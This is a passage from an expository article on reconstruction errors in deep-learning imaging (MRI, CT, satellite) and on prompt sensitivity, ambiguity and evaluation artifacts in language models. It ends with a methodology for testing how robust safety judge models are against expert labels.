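of x + d. In the two-pixel example, let x be (1, 0) and let d be (−1, 1), which changes the measurements by 0.02. A decoder with L = 3 that recovers (0, 1) to within 0.02 must return something within 0.14 of (0, 1) when the truth is (1, 0). This decoder is very stable, and its error comes from responding less than the task requires.

To demonstrate the effect, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a brain image containing two artificial details from a simulated scan with 20 percent of the coefficients. One detail, a drawing of Mickey Mouse, lay in the null space. The other, a thumb, changed the measurements noticeably. When the network was given a scan of the same brain without either detail, it added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

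The second theorem extends this to a set of training images. If a decoder has small errors on all of them, there are infinitely many larger classes of images that contain the training set and on which the decoder adds a false detail or removes a real one for every image outside that set. The proof constructs each class by adding images that differ from a training image by a nearly invisible detail. An algorithm that has information about the class can compute networks without such errors, using noise-free measurements and exact arithmetic. The theorem therefore shows that low training and test errors cannot rule out false details, but not that real brain scans form such a class.

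The third theorem is the general form of the trade-off between accuracy and stability. If a decoder recovers two images x and x′ with errors below η, and their measurements differ by at most η, then it magnifies some change of size at most η by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η.

For the two pixels and η = 0.02, this is about 69. The same bound applies if the decoder recovers x but returns a very different image for x′. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an experiment adapted from Genzel, Macdonald and März's *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained three networks on the same images, using about 17 percent of the coefficients. The measurements had no noise for one network, a little for another and a lot for the third. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, and the one trained with the most noise was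 the least accurate and the most stable.

Random noise can have the same effects as a deliberately chosen perturbation, but the theorem showing this is weaker than its title, "Instabilities and hallucinations are not rare events", suggests. For ordinary random noise, it proves only that the probability of a bad result is above zero, which could be as low as one scan in a trillion. The probability comes close to one if the noise has a small nonzero average in a suitably chosen direction. Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not specify how strong the noise is, though under further assumptions they show that weak noise is enough when the number of measurements is very large. In one of their examples, noise with an average of zero made the network DeepMRI-net erase a feature of the image.

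A last theorem explains why training may not find the best possible decoder. Training data pair each measurement with the image that produced it. When only the sum y of two pixels is measured, the reconstruction with the smallest worst-case error for y = 1 is (0.5, 0.5), but a training set made from (1, 0) and (0, 1) doesn't include that answer. In image classification, by contrast, every correctly labelled example is a sample of the function the network has to learn.

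### Computing the smallest unavoidable error

The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between any two images in it. Every decoder is wrong by at least half the diameter on at least one image in the set, by the same argument as for the two pixels. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements, and no decoder can have a worst-case error smaller than half of it.

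Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, estimate the diameter from a collection of realistic images. For a given measurement y, they simulate the measurement of every image in the collection and keep the images whose simulated measurements match y to within the noise. The estimate is the distance between the two most different images they keep. It can be too low, because the collection may lack a realistic image that also fits, but never too high. Half the estimate is therefore a lower limit on the error, even for a small collection. They prove that the estimate converges to the true diameter as the collection grows, provided that the sampling reaches every part of the class. A person can also look at the two images and judge whether the difference matters.

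The first check on a decoder is whether its output is consistent, meaning that a simulated scan of the reconstructed image agrees with y to within the noise. A realistic, consistent reconstruction has a small backward error, since it is exactly right for measurements very close to the actual ones. Its forward error can still be as large as the diameter of the feasible set, but no larger, because the true image and the reconstruction both belong to that set. A realistic reconstruction with a larger error must be inconsistent, and the decoder is at fault.

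If the scanner's noise is at most ε, a consistent decoder can add or remove only details that change the measurements by at most 2ε. This is because the simulated measurements of the reconstruction and those of the true image each lie within ε of y, so they are at most 2ε apart.

The second check tests whether the decoder could have missed a specific detail, such as a cyst. Iagaru and colleagues take the detail from another scan, remove the part of it that the scanner would register, and paste the rest into the reconstruction. If the result looks realistic and still shows a cyst, the measurements cannot rule the cyst out. If removing that part has made the detail unrecognisable, a consistent decoder could not have missed it. This check requires a known, linear measuring process.

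### Decoders that are too stable

Stability can itself guarantee false details. Iagaru and colleagues consider a decoder that returns only realistic images and hardly changes its output, whatever noise the scanner adds to y. The feasible set contains an image at least half the set's diameter away from this output. If that image is the true one, the decoder's realistic output has a false detail at least that large. The same holds for a consistent decoder that returns several nearly identical images for each y.

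Suppose the two-pixel scanner takes both measurements with noise slightly above 0.01, and the only realistic images are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A decoder that returns (1, 0) for every reading near (1, 0) is perfectly stable there, but it puts the light in the wrong pixel whenever the true image is (0, 1). It could avoid this error by returning both images, or by returning (0.5, 0.5), which is visibly unrealistic.

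Iagaru and colleagues conclude that adding noise during training does not protect against false details. This is compatible with the experiment on the three networks, in which training with noise made the decoder more stable. Greater stability reduces the harm from small perturbations, but if two realistic images fit the same measurements, the network will still return only one of them or a blurred mixture of the two.

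### Digits, brain scans and satellite pictures

Iagaru and colleagues first tested their theory on handwritten digits, which they shrank from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels. They trained networks to restore the originals at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. Without noise, no two digits had the same small version, so the estimated kernel size was zero. The network trained without noise added no false details to the first 100 test images and also restored the omitted digits. The network trained at a noise level of 0.3 added some, and the one trained at 0.6 added more and worse ones. The most similar small images were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.6 could make one look like another.

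In one case, the third network turned a 4 into a 9. In the region where the two digits differ, the average error per pixel was 0.90, compared with 0.37 for a 7 that it restored correctly. At that noise level, the two digits could have produced the same measurements, which is why the network could not tell them apart. It probably produced a 9 because its training data included 9s but no 4s.

The brain experiment simulated an MRI scan eight times as fast as normal. The collection had more than 16,500 images, but no two had measurements similar enough for noise to explain the difference. Iagaru and colleagues therefore made pairs by pasting in details. They could add or remove blood vessels, replace the central ventricle (a fluid-filled space), or add a pineal cyst. The altered images still looked realistic and gave almost the same measurements. The tested decoder, a standard network called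 a U-Net, returned nearly the same reconstruction with and without each detail, so it would have missed a real cyst of this kind. Any other decoder given the same measurements would have had to guess. A larger mass changed the measurements noticeably, and removing the part of it that did so altered its appearance.

Repeating the ventricle replacement 2,000 times gave 1,686 pairs after poor matches and inconsistent reconstructions were excluded. In each pair, the larger of the U-Net's two errors was usually above the lower limit of half the distance between the images, but of the same order of magnitude. To reach that limit, the U-Net would have had to return the average of the two images, but it usually returned something that matched neither. Part of the remaining error may come from the network, and part may come from other realistic images that fit the measurements but that nobody constructed.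 The simulation used a single receiver coil, whereas the scanners that produced the original data have several. The extra coils provide additional measurements, so the ambiguity may be smaller in practice.

The satellite task was to sharpen Sentinel-2 images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. Iagaru and colleagues divided 179 pairs of images into more than 160,000 small patches, which gave them many patches with similar low-resolution versions. The decoder was a diffusion model, which generates images using random numbers. Its errors were close to the lower limit on error, apparently because it returned blurred patches near the middle of the feasible set. A different decoder could therefore hardly improve the worst-case error on these patches. In individual pictures, the measurements were enough to tell that a group of houses was there, but not whether certain buildings were in good condition.

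### Instability caused by the network

Earlier experimental work attributed the sensitivity to the networks. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles. They searched for tiny perturbations that changed a network's output as much as possible, inserted small symbols and letters to see whether these would appear in the reconstruction, and varied the number of measurements. The table shows the main results, with a dash where the paper describes no result.

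| Network | Scan | Tiny perturbations | Small inserted details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe errors | Preserved | Better images |
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Severe errors | Preserved | Not possible with this network |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe errors | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT | Clear errors, less severe | — | Worse images |
| Ell 50 | CT, trained only on ellipses | — | All lost | Worse images |
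| DAGAN | Brain MRI | — | Badly blurred | Worse images |

Antun and colleagues tested whether the measurements were responsible by giving the same perturbed data to a classical compressed-sensing method. Its images hardly changed, so the measurements did allow a stable reconstruction. The classical method was also sometimes more accurate on unperturbed data, so the trade-off between accuracy and stability is unlikely to explain all of the networks' sensitivity. The deterioration with more measurements is even clearer evidence that the problem lies in the networks, because additional measurements of the same quality can only rule out possible images and so cannot make the task harder.

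The comparison has a weakness, however, because the search looked for perturbations that harm the network, and a classical method may be vulnerable to different ones. Genzel and colleagues therefore also tested the stability of classical methods, as did Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. Gottschling and colleagues summarise the two studies as showing that both kinds of method are susceptible to worst-case noise and to data unlike those they were designed for. Darestani and colleagues also included untrained networks, which are fitted to a single scan without training images. They concluded that the best trained networks give better images than traditional methods "without compromising robustness". According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, they even found the networks more robust.

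If every method fails under perturbations of the same size, the cause is more likely to be the measurements. Gottschling and colleagues mention this possibility for the MRI tests of Darestani and colleagues, because the reconstruction problem is moderately ill-conditioned when a scan records very few coefficients. But they also cite other studies in which classical methods withstood worst-case noise, and suggest that implementation details matter. For some matrices A, theory guarantees that a sparse method is stable for every sparse image. If a network fails where that guarantee applies, the instability comes from the network.

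Even then, it may be impossible to compute a better network. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved in 2022 that for some inverse problems a stable and accurate network exists, but no algorithm can compute it, however much data and computing power it uses. TheScienceBreaker's *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, a summary for general readers, adds that the answer depends on the accuracy required. An algorithm might find a network accurate to two digits even when none can find one accurate to three. Like the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues on training classifiers, this result concerns specially constructed problems. In these problems the measurements contain enough information, so the failure does not come from the conditioning of the reconstruction task.

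### More measurements or a different decoder

The remedy depends on which of these failures has occurred.

| Observation | Likely source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two realistic images with an important difference both fit the measurements | Measurements | More measurements or less noise |
| A simulated scan of the reconstruction disagrees with the measurements | Decoder | A decoder that enforces agreement |
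| A tiny change ruins one decoder's images, but searches find no such change for another decoder of similar accuracy | Decoder | The other decoder, or training with noise |
| Tiny changes ruin the images of every decoder tried | Probably the measurements, possibly a shared weakness | More measurements, if the feasible sets are large |
| Additional measurements make the images worse | Decoder | Retraining for the new measurements |

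For a hospital, more measurements usually mean a longer scan. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* notes that the risk of false details rises as scans get faster, and it recommends similar caution with classical acceleration methods. If the concern is a small cyst, the extra measurements should be ones that a cyst of that size would change by clearly more than the noise, and they need not cover the whole image equally well. The decoder must also be able to use them. A hospital that lengthened its scans but kept a network like DAGAN could get worse images than before.

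## Ambiguous questions and unstable answers in language models

A question can have several reasonable answers, just as an incomplete scan can fit several images. Someone who asks a hospital database how many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis, a skin disease, may mean their age today or their age at diagnosis. If a language model returns two different numbers, it may have answered two versions of the question correctly or answered one version inconsistently. Telling which happened requires a way to compare questions, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between sentences.

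### Distance in meaning

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question that asks which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. Deleting "not" removes three letters and makes the other three animals correct. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" alters six letters and should not affect the answer, but it made a language model switch from the right option to a wrong one. A distance that counts letters would treat the second change as larger, even though only the first changes the question's meaning. The distance therefore has to reflect meaning, with two wordings that mean the same at distance zero.

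The condition number is undefined for two wordings with the same meaning, because the change in meaning is zero and we would have to divide by it. But it is easier to separate the model's sensitivity from the task's in this case. If the question has one right answer, any change in the model's answer is excess sensitivity, and at least one of the answers is wrong. Researchers therefore usually count how often the answer changes across a set of rewordings. A model can also be too insensitive, such as when it gives the same answer to a question with and without "not".

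Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measure distance inside the model instead. If h₀ and h₁ are the vectors at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities the model then gives the right next token, a first-order approximation yields

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≲ ‖gradient at h₀‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

This bound has the same form as the bound on the forward error, with the gradient in place of the condition number. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the two vectors grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Forcing the vectors to be equal at one layer made the model less sensitive to wording. However, the distance in this bound comes from the model, and an ideal model would make it zero for prompts that mean the same thing. The bound therefore describes only the model, not the task. The approximation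 is also unreliable over large distances.

If the distance between two questions is measured by meaning, someone must judge whether a rewording keeps the meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check samples of its altered questions and three experts to check the riskiest kinds, such as questions with common words deleted. In 99.8 percent of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to reword 285 prompts and two others to independently compare each rewording with the original. The paper's findings held for the 262 prompts in the final comparison, though other rewordings could still have an effect.

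### More than one right answer

"Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has at least two right answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Is a Clarification?* to define a question's ambiguity as the number of correct answers it allows. The task function then assigns each question a set of answers.

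When a question is ambiguous, a changed answer doesn't necessarily imply an error. If a model is asked who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book* and names Sterling Holloway for one wording and Scarlett Johansson for another, both answers are right, because each voiced the character in a different film. An answer outside this set is still wrong. Adding "in the 1967 animated film" leaves only Holloway, so any further variation must come from the model. Researchers could therefore separate variation due to the question's ambiguity from variation due to the model by spelling out each reading of the question and asking the model to answer each one several times.

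Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into two scores. They work at the drug company Bayer, where a language model translates questions about patients into database queries. Their method has five steps:

1. Write out several readings of the question.
2. For each reading, have the model generate several queries, run them on the database and put the results into words.
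3. Have a second language model rate the similarity of every pair of readings and every pair of answers from 0 to 1.
4. Compute an ambiguity score from the similarities between readings.
5. Remove the part of the similarity between answers that the readings account for, and compute an instability score from the rest.

The ambiguity score is an entropy, which measures how evenly weight is spread over different possibilities. For two readings with similarity s, the method assigns weights in the ratio 1 to e^(−2τs), where τ is a constant that Ziletti and D'Ambrosi set to 10. The entropy is 1 bit if the readings have nothing in common, because the weights are then equal, and practically zero if the readings are the same. At a similarity of 0.5 it is below 0.001 bits, so with this setting only readings that the second model rates as almost unrelated count as ambiguity.

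For the fifth step, let R be the table of similarities between answers, I the table of similarities between readings, and C a table that records which reading produced which answer. The remainder is

S = R − C (I + 0.001 · identity)⁻¹ Cᵀ.

For jointly normal variables, the same kind of formula gives the variation left in some of them once the others are known. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi also tried simply subtracting the ambiguity score from the total entropy, but the result was negative in 37 to 60 percent of cases.

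They tested how well the instability score predicts failure. A question counted as a failure if fewer than 80 percent of its answers were right for the reading that produced them. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AmbigQA and SituatedQA are collections of general-knowledge questions with several readings. The last column covers 109 clinical questions at four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

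| Model | AmbigQA | SituatedQA | Clinical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79–0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.61–0.74 |
| Qwen3 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| All five together | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The score was little better than guessing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 on the general-knowledge questions. A score like this can fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi believe this explains Gemini 3 Pro's results on the clinical questions.

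On the clinical questions, the instability score did much better than a simpler score that measures how much the answers differ but ignores the readings (0.76 against 0.60). But this advantage depends on the constant τ. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi set τ to 2 instead of 10, the two scores performed almost identically (0.746 and 0.742).

In a test closer to everyday use, a language model wrote the readings itself. The simpler score then predicted errors slightly better, at 0.69 against 0.65, though the difference could be due to chance. Dividing the queries by both scores was more informative. The error rate was 1.5 percent when both were low, 3.3 percent when only ambiguity was high, 3.8 percent when only instability was high and 8.9 percent when both were high. This last group accounted for a quarter of the queries and half of the errors.

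Ziletti and D'Ambrosi recommend asking the user for clarification when ambiguity is high and having a person review the answer when instability is high. In their closest test of asking for clarification, the system itself chose the most plausible reading and rewrote the question to match. Accuracy rose from 94.7 to 95.4 percent in one configuration and fell from 96.9 to 95.6 percent in another. Asking the user might work better, because the user knows which reading they meant.

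### Texts that divide people

Human disagreement can also reveal ambiguous inputs, without anyone having to list the possible readings. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 14 published political science studies that had sorted texts into categories. They drew 100 texts from each, along with one yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech uses moral rhetoric. Thirteen language models and the three authors answered the questions using the same written instructions, called a codebook.

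The three people agreed on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts and split on 395. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is the chance that two models picked at random, possibly the same one twice, give different answers. In the seven studies where people agreed most, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts the three people agreed on and 0.250 for texts they split on. In the other seven studies, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239.

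The three people were not specialists in most of the subjects, so some of their disagreement might have come from a lack of expertise. Nakamura and colleagues therefore asked five experts to classify 20 texts each from two of the studies. The experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but 60 percent on texts where the models were most divided.

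Seven of the models also classified every text ten times, with some randomness in their choice of words. The table shows how often a model gave the same text more than one label.

| Model | Texts on which people agreed | Texts on which people split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
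| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, Llama and the larger Qwen model, labels changed significantly more often on the disputed texts, so ambiguity probably contributes to their instability. For the other four, the difference could be due to chance. Since every model read the same texts, the large differences between models must come from the models. The smaller Qwen model kept the same label on 98 percent of the disputed texts, so ambiguity evidently does not force a model to be unstable. That consistency doesn't make its labels more accurate, and it hides the fact that another label was defensible. Similarly, a reconstruction program that always returns the same one of two possible images is no more accurate for doing so, and it hides the other possibility.

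### Rewriting the codebook

Disagreement alone does not prove that a text is ambiguous, because people also disagree about difficult sums that have only one right answer. One way to test for ambiguity is to change the rule and see whether the disagreement disappears.

Nakamura and colleagues revised the codebook for a study of advice to American presidents during Cold War crises, in which coders had to decide whether a text was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. Three people and 13 models classified 100 texts with the original codebook and again with the revised one. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most recent models also agreed more with the people, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64.

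This experiment changes the task, because the codebook determines the right label. The texts and the models' weights stayed the same, so the change in agreement must come from the new rule or from how people and models responded to it. The main difference between the two printed codebooks is that the new one adds four worked examples, although Nakamura and colleagues describe it as having clearer definitions and more explicit rules. These examples make the models' improvement harder to interpret, because Qin and colleagues found that worked examples make models less sensitive to wording in general. The improvement among people is better evidence that the old rule was unclear.

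Even that evidence is limited, because one of the three people had written the new codebook and all three had seen the texts before. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited crowd workers and randomly assigned some to the old codebook and others to the new one. The clearer codebook improved the crowd workers' coding too, which familiarity with the texts cannot explain. Two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the new codebook, so their remaining disagreement with people probably comes from the models.

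Some texts remain ambiguous under any usable rule, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 30 of 100 speeches clearly use moral rhetoric, 60 clearly do not and 10 could go either way, the share that uses moral rhetoric is between 30 and 40 percent.

### Errors in scoring

Rigid scoring can make a model look unstable even when the question is clear and the model's answers are consistently right. Tests often use a program that looks for an answer in a fixed format, such as a letter, or that compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers without checking the text it writes. A model that writes out the right option in words may then get no credit.

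*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models with 12 differently worded prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, the scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas, and its results were about the same as the model judge's. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a paper on giving psychological questionnaires to language models, discusses the related problem that a model that has to choose from a fixed list can give a different answer from the one it would give freely.

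Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but some of it remained when people scored the answers. The scorers checked one model's answers to all 12 templates on 50 questions from each of six tests. For 27 percent of the questions, some of the 12 answers were right and others wrong. Gemma-2's overall accuracy on the science questions hardly changed across templates, yet it had mixed results on 7 of the 50. Gains on some questions must have roughly cancelled out losses on others, so a stable average can hide a good deal of excess sensitivity.

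In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that 54 percent of the variability on individual examples in four models came from particular combinations of wording and example. A wording was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. Sadrieh also found a training method that nearly halved this variability with little loss of accuracy. When a model trains on several wordings of an instruction, the wordings often push the same weight in opposite directions, and the method resolves these conflicts instead of averaging them. The questions stayed the same, so the variability that the method removed must have come from the model.

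Model judges can be unreliable too, though Hua and colleagues got similar results with a second judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing a judge by adding typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to its prompt and checking whether its scores change.

Repeating the original prompt is another useful comparison, since random word choice and rounding can change an answer on their own. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, compared the criticisms that a model extracted from the same reviews in different runs. On one measure, the criticisms from two runs with the original prompt overlapped by 0.683, and those from runs with a reworded prompt overlapped with the original by 0.751. Without the repeated run, a reader might have attributed the differences to the rewording, although they also occur without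 it.

### How sensitive recent models are

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models from 2025, along with several open models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. For each test, it counts only the change of that kind that lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | Typing errors, spacing and missing words | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
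|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Three of the four models handled paraphrases well, but damaged words lowered the scores of all four. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with its normal settings. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across three kinds of word damage only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

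Romanou and colleagues also try to separate the difficulty of the questions from the brittleness of the model. They record whether each answer is right and split the variance of these results into two parts. One part comes from differences between questions in how often the model gets them right, and the other from results that change when a question is reworded. Rewording accounted for about half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

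Wording can account for a large share of the variance even when a model is almost always right. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other two right for half of the wordings. The variance between questions is 0.0049 and the variance between wordings is 0.0050, so wording accounts for about half of the total, although the model is right 99 percent of the time. The share due to differences between questions also depends partly on the model. A question that one model always gets wrong may be easy for another model or for a person, so Romanou and colleagues describe this kind of difficulty as conditional on the model. Because they ran each prompt only once, the share they attribute to wording also includes random variation.

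Models answer opinion questions, which have no single right answer, less consistently than factual ones. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, varied the prompts for three collections of factual questions and three political or value surveys. On average, 85 percent of a model's answers to different versions of a factual question matched its most common answer, compared with 79 percent for opinion questions. The figures were 94 and 89 percent when only the wording changed, but 49 and 33 percent when the order of the options changed.

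Reordering the options does not change which opinions are defensible, so a model that changes its answer is responding to something irrelevant, even if neither answer is wrong. But the measured effect of option order may come partly from the scoring. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct option "when one exists", and opinion questions have none. If they compared those answers by letter, a model that always chose the same opinion would have been scored as inconsistent whenever that opinion moved to a different letter.

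Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found that models were less sensitive if they were larger, had additional training on instructions or used all their weights for every word. However, their measure tracks how combinations of words influence the model's score for the right answer, and most of these influences changed noticeably even when the answer stayed the same. The measure can therefore detect instability that a user would never see.

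### When a model knows only one reading

Tang and colleagues object to treating ambiguity as a property of the question. A model trained without any information about the 1967 *Jungle Book* film can give only one of the two answers. They therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of right answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers the model can give. For the snake question, the world ambiguity is at least two, but the model ambiguity can be two, one or zero.

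The distinction between task and model still holds despite this objection, because replacing the model changes only the model ambiguity. World ambiguity depends on facts and on what people accept as a reasonable reading, so it can change when those do, as it did when the 2016 film came out. The two quantities are related much as the task margin and the model margin are. World ambiguity determines whether a single answer might miss what the user meant, and model ambiguity determines whether the model could offer an alternative.

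Both model ambiguity and world ambiguity are difficult to measure. To estimate model ambiguity, Tang and colleagues ask a model to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and then answer each clarified question several times. They keep the answers that the model gives reliably. This removes many invented alternatives, but a false answer also passes if the model gives it consistently. Measuring world ambiguity depends on human-compiled lists of right answers, and Tang and colleagues found enough gaps and errors in a standard collection that they made a corrected version of 100 questions.

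Tang and colleagues found that several existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than guessing at detecting model ambiguity, although earlier work had found that they detect world ambiguity well. Confusing the two kinds of ambiguity can also affect Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's method when a language model writes the readings. If that model knows only the 2016 film, it may produce a single reading and answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time. Both scores would then be close to zero, although the question has another right answer. A second model or a person who knows the 1967 film could supply the missing reading.

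## Finding the source of brittleness in safety decisions

Companies that run chatbots often use a second language model, known as a safety judge or guard model, to decide whether a request or an answer is harmful. It receives the text and a written policy, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". If a slight rewording reverses the verdict, the judge may be at fault, the rewording may have changed the correct verdict, or the policy may not settle the case. The task function maps each text to the verdict that informed people reach when they apply the policy. It has no known formula, so people have to judge each text individually.

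### The procedure

Five steps help to separate these causes for a particular judge:

1. Fix the kind of change, such as rewording one sentence, and its largest permitted size. Include some changes that should reverse the verdict.
2. Have several experts label both versions of each text under the policy. They work blind, without seeing the other version, one another's labels or the judge's verdicts.
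3. Compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. Count its reversals, or flips, separately for pairs where the right label stays the same, pairs where it changes and pairs that divide the experts. Also run the judge several times on identical texts, because some flips occur without any change.
4. Repeat the test with retrained copies of the judge and with models from other families.
5. Change the policy text while keeping the judge, and change the judge while keeping the policy. Whenever the policy's meaning changes, have the experts label the texts again.

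A test without any changes that should reverse the verdict would favour a judge that calls everything safe, since such a judge never flips.

### An invented example

Suppose three experts label 1,000 requests and a rewording of each. They count as agreeing on a pair only if they are unanimous about the original and unanimous about the rewording. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Experts' labels | Pairs | Judge flips | Share |
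|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both versions | 900 | 50 | 5.6% |
| Different for the two versions | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Experts split | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

The raw flip rate of 11 percent is about twice the excess flip rate of 5.6 percent. It also does not count failures to flip, which occurred in four of the 40 pairs where the verdict should have changed (10 percent).

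With only two possible labels, each of the 50 excess flips contains exactly one wrong verdict, and so does each of the four missed changes. The other pairs on which the experts agree contain either no wrong verdicts or two. Both verdicts are wrong, for example, if the judge goes from "unsafe" to "safe" when the right label goes from "safe" to "unsafe". One therefore has to check the verdicts as well as the flips. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often adding retrieved documents to the input flips a guard model's verdict. It similarly separates flips that create an error from flips that correct one.

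The excess rate is more certain than the rate of missed changes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 7 percent, while the interval for missed changes runs from 4 to 23 percent because that rate was measured on only 40 pairs. The 60 split pairs add further uncertainty. If each of them has a single right answer that the experts failed to settle, the excess rate could be anywhere from 5.3 to 8.0 percent, and the rate of missed changes anywhere from 6 to 53 percent. To measure missed changes well, the company needs many more pairs in which the right label changes.

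### How far people disagree about harm

Some split pairs may result from slips in labeling. Three experts give six labels to each pair. If each label has a 1 percent chance of being a slip, at least one slip occurs in 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent, of pairs. Slips alone would then produce about 59 of the 60 splits in the example. The company can check whether slips are the cause by having the experts label the texts again some weeks later. The experts are likely to split again on an unclear pair, while new slips will mostly fall on different pairs.

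Real disagreement about harm can be far larger than this. *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, describes 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the United States. Removing 19 raters for poor work left 104 ratings per conversation. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's label in 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4 percent the reverse occurred. Aroyo and colleagues note that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. *PluriHarms* (2026) points out that DICES did not systematically seek out contested cases. But its conversations came from people trying to provoke unsafe answers, so ordinary requests may cause less disagreement.

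Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreement. They fitted a short list of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misread the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although they were instructed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others disagreed with the experts where the policy was unclear, for instance on whether it is enough for a chatbot to change the subject. Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups, which they attribute to differing values, though they add that unclear wording and differing values are often hard to tell apart.

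Misreading cannot explain most of the 34 percent, because it makes raters stricter than the expert, and in most of the disputed conversations the majority of raters was more lenient.

Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement on the eight rated qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values below 0.40 are usually considered unacceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The differences were systematic, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, such as avoiding risk above all or keeping the person engaged. Averaging their ratings may therefore produce a compromise that matches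 none of their views of good care.

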